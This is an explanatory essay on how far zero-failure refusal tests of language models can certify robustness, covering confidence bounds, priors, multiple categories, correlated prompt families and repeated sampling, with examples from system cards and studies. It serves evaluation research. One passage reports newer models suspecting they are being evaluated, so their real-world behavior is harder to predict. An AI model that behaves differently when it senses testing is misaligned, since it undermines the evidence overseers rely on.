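# Limits of Certifying Refusal Robustness from Finite Test Sets

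## What a refusal test measures and what certifying it would mean

Developers train large language models to withhold certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a weapon. A refusal test checks how well that training works. A tester sends the model harmful requests and counts the refusal failures, which are responses that give the help the developer wanted withheld. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that regulators have begun to treat evaluations of this kind as their main empirical evidence.

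Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful requests (the size of AdvBench, a widely used public collection), samples one response to each, and finds that the model refused every time. This result describes only those 520 responses, while certifying the model means making a claim about responses nobody has looked at. A certificate here is a guarantee with a stated scope, a confidence level and a set of assumptions.

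### How the test runs

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure. A system responds to a prompt under some configuration, which includes the sampling settings and the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's message). A judge, which may be a person, a string-matching program or another language model, scores the response 1 if it meets the criteria for failure and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the observed failure rate.

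That rate is an estimate of something the tester cannot see directly. The test set stands in for a whole distribution of harmful prompts, and the judge stands in for the true criterion of what counts as a failure. Both can be poor substitutes. If the true failure rate is α, and the judge catches a share TPR of real failures while wrongly flagging a share FPR of acceptable responses, then the expected observed rate is

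TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If a judge catches four in five failures and raises no false alarms, a true failure rate of 1 percent would give an expected measured rate of 0.8 percent. A count of zero therefore means only that the judge detected no failures.

A model may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, because its responses are partly random. A language model writes one word-fragment at a time, usually picking each at random with weights that it computes from the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how often it strays from the likeliest choice. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, collecting 20 responses to each prompt, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the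 label changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the prompts. Some of these changes did not come from random sampling. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest fragment, 5 to 12 percent of prompts changed label across seeds, which Larsen attributes to floating-point arithmetic and noise in the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts with changing labels was 27 percent with the first judge and 32 percent when a second judge model applied the same rubric. These figures overstate how often responses to seriously harmful requests change, because they count changes from refusal to partial answer and because requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category. The study also covered only small models. Still, whatever the exact percentages, a single refusal does not show that a model would refuse the same prompt again.

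Commercial developers run the same kind of test on a larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of requests across 16 policy areas in seven languages, scored by the share of prompts whose response did not facilitate the harm. The model scored 94.67 percent on its own and 99.53 percent with the system prompt of the claude.ai product. The failure rate fell from 5.33 to 0.47 percent, about elevenfold, with no change to the model's weights. Any certificate would therefore have to name the configuration it covers. It would also have to name the scoring rule, because Anthropic grades conservatively. Its graders flagged many responses that declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, even where the response discouraged the activity.

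A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on such a test. Anthropic therefore also tests benign requests on the same sensitive subjects, and Fable 5.1 refused none of them on its own and 0.34 percent on claude.ai. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 100 percent on harmful single-message child safety requests. Anthropic prints no error margin for that score, though it prints one for scores below 100 percent.

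### How many wordings one request has

If a request has 20 places where the writer could choose among five wordings without changing what is being requested, it has 5^20 versions, or about 95 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 3,000 years, and a twenty-first such place would multiply the time by five. This count excludes versions in other languages, of other lengths, or with the sentences in a different order.

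Most of those versions are near-copies of one another, and a model may well treat almost all of them alike. Their number is therefore not in itself evidence of danger. But there are too many to check them all, so any belief about the untested versions has to rest on inference from the tested ones or on other knowledge about the model.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, so users will reach wordings that no tester tried.

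### Three different guarantees

For a fixed prompt x, the per-prompt failure probability p(x) is the chance that a single sampled response is a refusal failure. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability and find that it is small but not zero for many queries. A tester who samples one response learns very little about p(x). If p(x) is 1 percent, the model refuses 99 times in 100, but a hundred responses to the same prompt would include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent.

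"The model reliably refuses" can then mean any of the following:

- **Average:** the average of p(x), over prompts drawn from a stated distribution D, is at most some small ε.
- **Nearly all prompts:** when x comes from D, the chance that p(x) exceeds a threshold τ is at most some small δ.
- **Worst case:** p(x) is at most τ for every x in a stated set S, for instance all 95 trillion versions of the request above.

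The worst-case guarantee has no distribution in it. It makes no difference how rarely anyone would write a given prompt.

An invented example shows how one guarantee can hold while another fails. A harmful request has only three wordings, and three models have the failure probabilities below.

| | Share of requests | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common wording | 90% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
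| Less common wording | 9.9% | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Rare wording | 0.1% | 0% | 90% | 2% |
| **Average failure rate** | | 0.79% | 0.09% | 2% |
| **Share of requests with p(x) above 5%** | | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| **Highest p(x)** | | 8% | 90% | 2% |

Suppose a model must meet three standards: an average of at most 1 percent, no more than 1 percent of requests with p(x) above 5 percent, and no wording with p(x) above 5 percent. Model X meets only the first. Model Y meets the first two and has by far the best average, but it fails the third because it gives the harmful help nine times in ten when a request uses the rare wording. Model Z fails only the first.

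If the average of p(x) is at most ε, then at most a share ε/τ of the prompts can have p(x) above τ. For example, if the average is 0.1 percent, at most 2 percent of prompts can exceed a 5 percent threshold. A worst-case guarantee over S also caps the average for any distribution of prompts within S, but a cap on the average does not by itself limit the worst case.

Real models show a milder version of this effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled responses from Llama 2 chat models to 100 harmful prompts under 49 sampling settings. The average failure rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But as temperature rose, p(x) fell for many individual prompts and rose from effectively zero to slightly above zero for others.

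The guarantee a developer should want depends on the harm. For harms that add up, such as abusive messages, the average failure rate is a reasonable target if the developer multiplies it by the volume of use. With an average failure rate of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent requests is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk, and they stress that for high-stakes behavior even one failure can be catastrophic. They also define a worst-query risk, the highest p(x) among the n queries that arrive. This is closer to the worst-case guarantee but still weaker, because it leaves out prompts that could have arrived and did not. An average offers little assurance against someone who deliberately searches for a wording that gets past the refusal, because that person has no reason to stay within the usual mix of requests.

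### Certifying one model and comparing two

Published results often compare models, whereas a certificate puts an upper limit on one model's failure rate. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's harmless response rate on single requests as slightly lower than that of Claude Opus 5. This could be true of two very safe models or two unsafe ones.

The two tasks also need very different amounts of testing. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has a less than 5 percent chance of passing 299 independent prompts without a failure, so 299 clean results are enough to reject that rate at the usual 5 percent level. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A set of 520 prompts is more than enough for the certification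 task but gives the tester only about a 23 percent chance of detecting that improvement.

Comparing two models also requires a judge that errs in the same way on both. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on each, but the expected observed failure rates are 60 and 46 percent because the judge overcounts failures on one system and undercounts them on the other. Certifying a single model doesn't require matching errors across systems, but failures the judge misses are still a problem.

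### What the 520 refusals have to support

The model that refused all 520 requests could still fail on any of them if its responses were sampled again, so even a claim confined to those prompts goes beyond the data. *New Report*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed items from performance on the wider population of similar items. A certificate must first justify generalizing from the sample to that wider population, the test distribution. If the 520 prompts are independent draws from it, the upper bound on the average failure rate is about 3/520 at 95 percent confidence; Kaur gives the exact figure as 0.57 percent.

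The next step is to go from the test distribution to the use distribution, the mix of requests the model receives once people use it. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that the two are the same, so that they can study the effect of scale on its own. Someone certifying a model cannot simply assume this. Kaur points out that, without some assumption linking the distributions, a clean result on one places no upper limit on the failure rate under the other.

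The problem would remain even if the requests matched word for word, because the model responds to its whole context, including signs that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic found two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict. In the notation above, a request that looks like a test item and the same request in the middle of a working session are different prompts, so they can have different values of p(x).

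The last step is to generalize from the requests people send to every wording they could send. For this step, Kaur asks for evidence that refusal reflects a lasting property of the model rather than familiarity with certain wordings. Such a property would make failures on new wordings less likely, but a worst-case guarantee requires more, and no random sample of prompts can provide one without further assumptions. For example, if a tester drew 520 requests independently from the mix for Model Y in the table, there would be a 59 percent chance of never drawing the rare wording and a 63 percent chance that the model would get a perfect score.

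## The upper bound that a test with no failures supports

A test with no failures is compatible with many failure rates, but it is unlikely under the higher ones. If a model's average failure rate is 0.1 percent, it has a 59 percent chance of refusing 520 independent prompts in a row. At 0.5 percent the chance falls to 7 percent, and at 1 percent to about half a percent. Someone who has seen 520 refusals can therefore reject the higher rates, and the rule of three gives the cutoff.

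### Deriving the rule of three

A trial here means drawing one prompt from the test distribution and sampling one response. Every trial ends in a refusal failure with the same probability p, the average failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance that the model passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

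Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the choice of 95 percent confidence. For 99 percent the numerator is about 4.6, and for 90 percent about 2.3.

The exact upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which comes from taking the nth root instead of logarithms. For 520 refusals, the bound is 0.574 percent, or about one failure in 174 responses.

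| Independent trials, no failures | Exact 95% bound | One failure in about | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 34 | 3% |
| 520 | 0.574% | 174 | 0.577% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 334 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.02995% | 3,340 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.002996% | 33,400 | 0.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 334,000 | 0.0003% |

Reducing the bound tenfold requires ten times as many prompts, which soon becomes impractical for very low failure rates. The table assumes independent trials, and similar prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

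The bound applies to whatever the tester counted as a trial. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, a blog post that derives the rule, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and concludes that fewer than 15 percent of pages have one. A commenter objected that 200 clean sentences would then give the same bound as 200 clean pages. The blogger replied that the number is the same, but it bounds the probability per sentence in one case and per page in the other. Similarly, a test of single responses limits the failure rate per response but doesn't directly limit the rate per conversation, since a conversation may contain dozens of responses.

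For a clean test, the same bound also supports a narrower claim that does not require random sampling of prompts. Suppose the tester used whatever 520 prompts were available, each with its own failure probability. If responses are independent, the chance of a clean test is the product of the 520 chances of passing. For a given average failure probability, that product is largest when all the probabilities are equal. If the average over these prompts were above 0.574 percent, a clean test would therefore occur less than 5 percent of the time, however unevenly the risk is spread among them.

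### Surgeons with perfect records

The rule became known through medicine. The statistician T. A. Louis described the bound in a 1981 note, and J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand presented it to doctors in a 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial with no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality. Kaur describes the mathematics of a red-team benchmark with no failures as a special case of their result.

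The surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to their own field in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. As keyhole surgery spread quickly, surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The group examined well-known reports of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which recorded a major blood vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the report. A bound of 12% corresponds to a series of about 25 patients. One of the reports had called keyhole appendix removal the method of choice, and Eypasch and colleagues considered such statements premature "or even irresponsible" if they rested on single studies.

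Researchers can also use the formula to decide how large a study should be. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that can cause permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients at a certain dose. If a researcher gives a protective treatment to seven patients and none of them loses hearing, the result rules out a 31 percent rate at 90 percent confidence. To rule out an average failure rate of 0.1 percent at 95 percent confidence, a refusal tester would need the model to refuse all of 2,995 prompts.

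### When the model fails once or twice

Many tests end with a few failures, and the rule of three does not cover them. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, extends the same reasoning to these tests. After k failures in n trials, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing k or fewer failures. With k = 0, this gives the equation above.

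Suppose the model fails on two of the 520 prompts, an observed rate of 0.38 percent. The tester adds up the chances of zero, one and two failures and looks for the p that satisfies

(1 − p)^520 + 520p(1 − p)^519 + 134,940p²(1 − p)^518 = 0.05.

The number 134,940 is the count of prompt pairs on which the two failures could occur. The solution is p = 1.21 percent, or about one in 83. At that rate, the chance of zero failures is 0.18 percent, of one failure 1.16 percent and of two failures 3.66 percent, which add up to 5 percent.

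The solution to this equation is the 95th percentile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistical software can compute. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this formula to bound the share of malicious inputs that a guardrail (a model that screens for attacks) fails to catch.

A single failure in 520 prompts raises the bound from 0.57 percent to 0.91 percent. With one failure, the tester would need 824 prompts to support a bound of 0.57 percent. The tester has to choose the number of prompts in advance. Someone who keeps adding prompts after each failure and stops when the bound is low enough will report bounds that are too low more often than the stated 5 percent.

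Clopper-Pearson also gives a lower bound on the failure rate, which is always zero after a test with no failures, so the 520 refusals are compatible with a model that never fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a lower bound of zero in an experiment where none of the sampled outputs was harmful.

Clopper-Pearson gives different upper bounds for the same test with no failures, depending on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. The 0.57 percent bound is one-sided and puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided 95 percent interval puts 2.5 percent on each side, and for 520 refusals its upper end is 0.71 percent.

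### Why the textbook interval has no width at zero

Most introductory courses teach a different interval for a proportion. It adds and subtracts a margin around the observed rate r:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary from test to test, so when the observed rate is zero, the estimated variation is also zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval would be the same after five refusals as it is after 520. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in emergency medicine, noted that the usual approximate methods cannot handle studies without adverse events, and that such studies often reported no interval.

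The formula is still unreliable when a test has only a few failures. With one failure in 520, it gives an interval from −0.18 to 0.57 percent. The lower end is impossible, and the upper end is no higher than the exact one-sided bound for a test with no failures. The lower end stays below zero until there are four failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how well this interval performs in small evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 tests per rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. With 100 questions, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and they did worse in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the test results, also contained the true rate less than 95 percent of the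 time.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that stays reasonable near 0 and 1. They advise against Clopper-Pearson because it is usually wider than necessary. This advice suits typical error bars on a benchmark score, but a certificate needs a bound that holds for every possible true rate. The one-sided Wilson bound for 520 refusals and no failures is 0.52 percent. A model with a failure rate just above that would still have a 6.7 percent chance of a clean test, so the Wilson bound would be too low more often than the allowed 5 percent. The simulations were not designed for this problem, since they spread true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and few fell near the extremes. For a certificate, Clopper-Pearson is the better choice, even though its bound is slightly wider.

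### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. If a tester repeated the whole test many times, at most 5 percent of the resulting bounds would fall below the model's true failure rate, whatever that rate is. The 95 percent is not the probability that the true rate is below the 0.57 percent calculated from one particular test, because the true rate is fixed and is either above or below that figure.

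A hypothetical population of models shows the difference. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts on each of 1,000 models, of which ten have a failure rate of 0.1 percent and 990 have a rate of 1 percent. On average, about six of the ten safer models pass without a failure. Each of the other 990 has only a half-percent chance of passing, so about five of them pass as well. Nearly half of the roughly 11 models that pass therefore have a failure rate above the 0.57 percent bound. The procedure's guarantee still holds, because it gave too low a bound to only about 33 of the 1,000 models, or 3.3 percent, including those that failed once and received a bound of 0.91 percent.

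The tester needs some prior knowledge of the mix of models, beyond the test result, to say how probable it is that a model with no failures has a true failure rate below the bound. Bowyer and colleagues point out that people commonly misread confidence intervals as giving this probability.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. The rate that best fits 520 refusals and no failures is zero, and 0.57 percent is the highest rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence.

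### The Bayesian reading

Bayesian statistics allows probability statements about the failure rate, but it requires a prior, which is a probability distribution that describes what the tester believed before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a new distribution, the posterior.

The usual priors for pass-or-fail data are beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior works roughly like an earlier test with a failures in a + b trials, and the tester updates it by adding the new failures to a and the new refusals to b. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After 520 refusals it becomes Beta(1, 521), whose 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/521), or 0.573 percent. A tester who accepts this prior can say there is a 95 percent probability that the failure rate is below 0.573 percent. This is almost identical to the exact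 confidence bound, because the two calculations differ by only one trial.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this agreement is misleading. Statisticians use several priors that are meant to express ignorance, and they give different bounds after a test with no failures. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, gives a bound of 0.37 percent for 520 refusals. The bound shrinks toward zero as both parameters do. All these priors also put half of their probability on failure rates above 50 percent, which hardly anyone would believe of a model trained to refuse.

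Winkler and colleagues prefer to use prior knowledge. In an example they take from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, doctors have given 167 patients a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8 percent for the new agent, 12 times the known risk of the old one, so a doctor who used this figure to choose between them would keep the old agent. With a prior centered on the old agent's risk, the bound is 0.11 percent and the chance that the next patient has a reaction is 0.022 percent.

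The second answer also has a weakness, because it lowers the estimated risk from 0.15 to 0.022 percent on weak evidence of an improvement. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 167 patients without a reaction would still occur 78 percent of the time. The estimate falls so far because the fitted prior puts about two-thirds of its probability on risks below one in a million. A doctor could agree with the average and the upper limit used to fit this prior without noticing that it puts so much probability on such small risks.

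Their other example shows that a high estimate of the false-positive rate is not always cautious, because it can make a sick child look healthy. Casey, the newborn daughter of one of the three authors, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Only about one baby in 250,000 has the disorder she tested positive for. If the test never gave false positives, Casey would certainly have it. If the false-positive rate were at the rule-of-three bound, her probability of having it would be only about 2 percent. The authors' own prior, which drew on medical experts, gave about 5 percent.

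Bowyer and colleagues defend the uniform prior because they want error bars to depend only on the benchmark results, and because they say the knowledge needed for a good informative prior is usually missing or unreliable. In additional simulations where models tended to perform very well or very badly, the uniform prior generally did no worse than the textbook interval. Matching the textbook interval is a low standard for a test with no failures, but their worry about unreliable priors applies strongly to refusal testing. Suppose a developer's experience with earlier models justifies a Beta(1, 999) prior, which has an average of 0.1 percent. This prior gives a 95 percent bound of 0.30 percent before the developer sends any prompts. After 520 refusals the bound is 0.20 percent, and about two-thirds of the evidence behind it comes from the prior. The prior's share of that evidence is worthless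 if the new model differs from the old ones in some way that affects refusals.

The choice depends on who will use the number. A developer deciding between two models needs a realistic probability of failure for each, and has good reason to use a prior and examine its shape. A regulator or customer may have no reason to share the developer's beliefs, and can check the confidence bound without relying on them.

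### Bounds for 20 categories at once

A single bound for the whole test can hide a weak category. Suppose the 520 prompts cover 20 categories of harm, with 26 prompts in each. A model that fails 5 percent of the time in one category and never in the others has an average failure rate of 0.25 percent, well under the bound. The model has a 26 percent chance of passing the whole test without a failure. A tester who wants a bound for each category has to compute each one separately, and 26 refusals out of 26 prompts give a bound of 10.9 percent.

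Separate bounds bring another problem, because each one can be too low. Suppose the tester runs 520 prompts in each of 20 categories, and the true failure rate in every category is just above 0.574 percent. Each category then has an almost 5 percent chance of passing without a failure and receiving a bound that is too low. If results are independent across categories, the chance of at least one such bound is about 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. This is the worst case, and if every true rate is below 0.574 percent, none of the 20 bounds can be too low.

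The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. The tester can therefore divide the 5 percent among the 20 categories and compute each bound with an error probability of 0.25 percent. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that reuse a benchmark while improving themselves, combines Clopper-Pearson limits in the same way.

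| Prompts per category, all refused | Total prompts | Bound for one category alone | Bound when all 20 must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 520 | 10.9% | 20.6% |
| 520 | 10,400 | 0.57% | 1.15% |
| 1,040 | 20,800 | 0.29% | 0.57% |

With 20 categories, the correction doubles the number of prompts needed per category for a given bound, because 0.05/20 is 0.0025, the square of 0.05. The number grows slowly from there, and at 400 categories it is three times what a single category would need.

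Whether the bounds need correcting depends on the claim. Someone who decided beforehand to look only at biological weapons can use the uncorrected bound for that category. A developer who claims that all 20 bounds hold, or who picks the best-performing category after seeing the results, needs the corrected bounds.

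## When tested prompts are not independent trials

The bound of 0.57 percent for 520 refusals assumes that every prompt is an independent draw from the test distribution. But test authors usually start with a few dozen requests or templates and create variants by changing the topic, rewording the sentence or adding a role-play scenario. Kaur points out that responses to variants of the same prompt are positively correlated, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent draws would.

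### Why families fail together

Suppose a tester uses ten prompts to ask a model for a scene in which a character explains how to do something harmful, with a different act in each. If the model learned in training to recognize this disguise, it will probably refuse all ten; otherwise, it will probably comply with several. Once the model has refused two or three, the others add little information.

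The within-family correlation r measures how strongly prompts in the same family tend to pass or fail together. It is 0 if their outcomes are independent and 1 if they always match. If the average failure rate is p and one prompt in a family has failed, the chance that another prompt in that family fails is p + r(1 − p). If p is 1 percent and r is only 0.1, that chance is 10.9 percent, compared with 1 percent for an unrelated prompt.

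Correlation makes the average result vary more from test to test. For families of m prompts, the variance is larger than for independent prompts by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r.

Some test sets group related prompts into families. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, for example, uses families with exactly five paraphrases per seed prompt. In a family of m prompts, each prompt contributes its own variance, and each of its m − 1 siblings adds r times that amount, where r is the correlation between outcomes in the same family. The total variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be if the prompts were independent. This factor is called the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to Kish's work on survey sampling. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective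 sample size.

If the 520 prompts form 52 families of ten and r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is about 274. If r is 1, each family amounts to a single trial, which leaves 52 trials and raises the upper bound on the average failure rate to 5.6 percent.

### Why the exact formula needs a different model

The exact formula from the previous section assumes a whole number of independent trials, but the effective sample size is usually a fraction (here 273.7). Rounding it to 274 and substituting it into the formula gives a bound of 1.09 percent. The substitution is also inexact because the design effect describes how much an average varies, while the bound for a clean test depends on the chance of seeing no failures at all. Kaur calls the substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model.

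In a beta-binomial model, each family has its own failure rate, which comes from a beta distribution with mean p, and prompts within the family then fail independently at that rate. The spread of the distribution determines r. For r = 0.1, the chance that a family of ten has no failures is the product

(1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × … × (1 − 9p/18).

The tester raises this product to the power of 52, one factor for each family, and solves for the p that makes the result 5 percent, which is 0.82 percent. Ten prompts in such a family are about as good as seven independent ones for catching a rare failure, while the design effect gives an equivalent of 5.3.

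| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Bound if used in the exact formula | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 274 | 1.09% | 0.82% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 141 | 2.11% | 1.33% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 95 | 3.12% | 1.96% |
| 1 | 10 | 52 | 5.60% | 5.60% |

The shortcut is too cautious here, by as much as 60 percent in the middle of the table. The beta-binomial bound depends on an assumption about how failure rates vary across families. If some families never failed and all the others shared a single failure rate, a correlation of 0.1 would give a bound of 0.89 percent instead of 0.82.

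### A clean test cannot reveal the correlation

A tester needs a value for the correlation r to use any of these bounds, but a test with no failures gives no way to estimate it. Every prompt has the same score, so there is no variation to split into within-family and between-family parts. Kaur suggests either estimating r from the run or stating an upper limit for it, but only the upper limit is available after a run with no failures.

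Other tests give a rough idea of how large the correlation might be. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which account for correlation between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was about three times as large. On MGSM, whose 2,500 questions are 250 math problems in ten languages each, it was 1.88 times as large. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 3.5, which for families of ten implies a correlation of about 0.28. Solving a math problem in ten languages is not the same as refusing ten versions of a request, but the result suggests that 0.1 may be optimistic.

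Clustered standard errors don't solve the problem when a test finds no failures, because every deviation is then zero and so is the clustered standard error. The method also needs many families, because with few it tends to understate the uncertainty. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50, which 52 families barely meet.

Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian beta-binomial model that puts a prior on the correlation instead of fixing it at a single value. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this model achieved the right coverage across sample sizes. The methods that failed included Clopper-Pearson, which assumes independence. But their prior puts half its weight on correlations above 0.59, and a test in which every prompt is refused does little to change that. For 520 refusals in 52 families, the model gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3.4 percent on the failure rate.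 This is six times the bound for independent prompts, and most of the difference comes from the prior.

A developer could estimate r from an earlier model that failed on some of the same families, though the new model may have different gaps. A regulator with no such data can set r to 1 and accept the bound of 5.6 percent. Writing more families would be better, because testing 520 unrelated requests takes no more model responses than testing 52 requests in ten versions each, and it removes the need to know r.

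Deleting near-duplicates helps only a little. Larsen pooled AdvBench with another public collection and removed prompts whose text was at least about 90 percent similar to one already included. That left 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, enough for a bound of 0.61 percent. This text comparison catches copies with a word changed, but it can miss prompts that ask for the same thing in different words or use the same disguise for different requests.

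### Several responses to one prompt

Sampling ten responses to each of 520 prompts produces 5,200 responses. Whether they count as 5,200 trials depends on the claim.

Suppose a tester samples ten responses to each of 520 prompts and the model refuses every time. If the responses are independent, all 5,200 count toward a claim about those prompts alone, and the model's average failure rate over them is below 0.058 percent at 95 percent confidence. A claim about the whole test distribution still rests on only 520 sampled prompts. A model that always fails on one prompt in 200 and never on the rest has a 7 percent chance of passing a test of 520 prompts, whether the tester samples one response to each or a thousand. Without some assumption about how the failure rate varies across prompts, the bound for the distribution stays at 0.57 percent.

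Miller separates the two sources of variation in a formula. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Testing more prompts reduces both the between-prompt and within-prompt terms of the variance, but collecting more responses per prompt reduces only the within-prompt term. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response per prompt to two reduces the total variance by a third, and no number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Pooling all the answers as if they were independent therefore gives the wrong standard error. *GYROval* calls this error pseudoreplication, following the ecologist Hurlbert, and treats the item as the proper unit of analysis.

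Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for more prompts either. It makes responses to the same prompt more alike, but Miller shows that this can move the variation from within prompts to between them, and in one of his examples the variance between questions triples. Lowering the temperature also changes the configuration being tested, so the bound would not cover a product that runs at a higher temperature.

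Repeated responses help establish a different guarantee, a limit on the share of prompts with a high p(x). A prompt with a 5 percent failure probability passes a single trial 95 percent of the time, but it passes all of 59 trials less than 5 percent of the time. If the model refuses in all 59 responses to each of 520 independent prompts, a total of 30,680 responses, the tester can conclude that at most 0.60 percent of the test distribution has p(x) above 5 percent. With one response per prompt, the limit is 11.5 percent.

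### Two studies of repeated sampling

Larsen's experiment also measured how well a smaller sample predicts the full set of 20 responses to a prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label among the 20 in 92.5 percent of cases. A sample of three matched it in 95.1 percent of cases, and a sample of ten in 97.8 percent. Temperature made a large difference. When Larsen held temperature fixed and compared single responses with the majority of five, agreement was 98.7 percent at temperature zero and 90.3 percent at 1.0.

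A certificate needs a stricter standard than matching the majority label. If a prompt produces 12 refusals and eight harmful answers, its majority label is "refusal", so a test that reproduces the label perfectly would miss a failure probability of 40 percent. Some mismatches also make the model look worse than it is, rather than better.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts a user would need to get a harmful answer. Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs produced at least one compliant response, and the median expected number of attempts for these pairs was two. An expected two attempts means the model complies about half the time, so in half of these pairs the model complied about as often as it refused, or more often. Larsen's description of the result as a weakness even in prompts that the model usually refuses therefore doesn't fit that half.

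Broadwater (2026) compared shallow and deep testing in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The study used about 225 prompts, five from each risk category of the public benchmark AIR-BENCH, on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. The shallow test took three samples per prompt at temperature zero. The deep test took 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

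In the shallow test, 81.7 percent of prompt-model combinations had no failures. Three clean responses only limit a prompt's p(x) to at most 63 percent at 95 percent confidence, while a hundred lower that limit to about 3 percent. Deeper sampling found intermittent failures in many prompts that had looked safe, and the failure rates of models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two.

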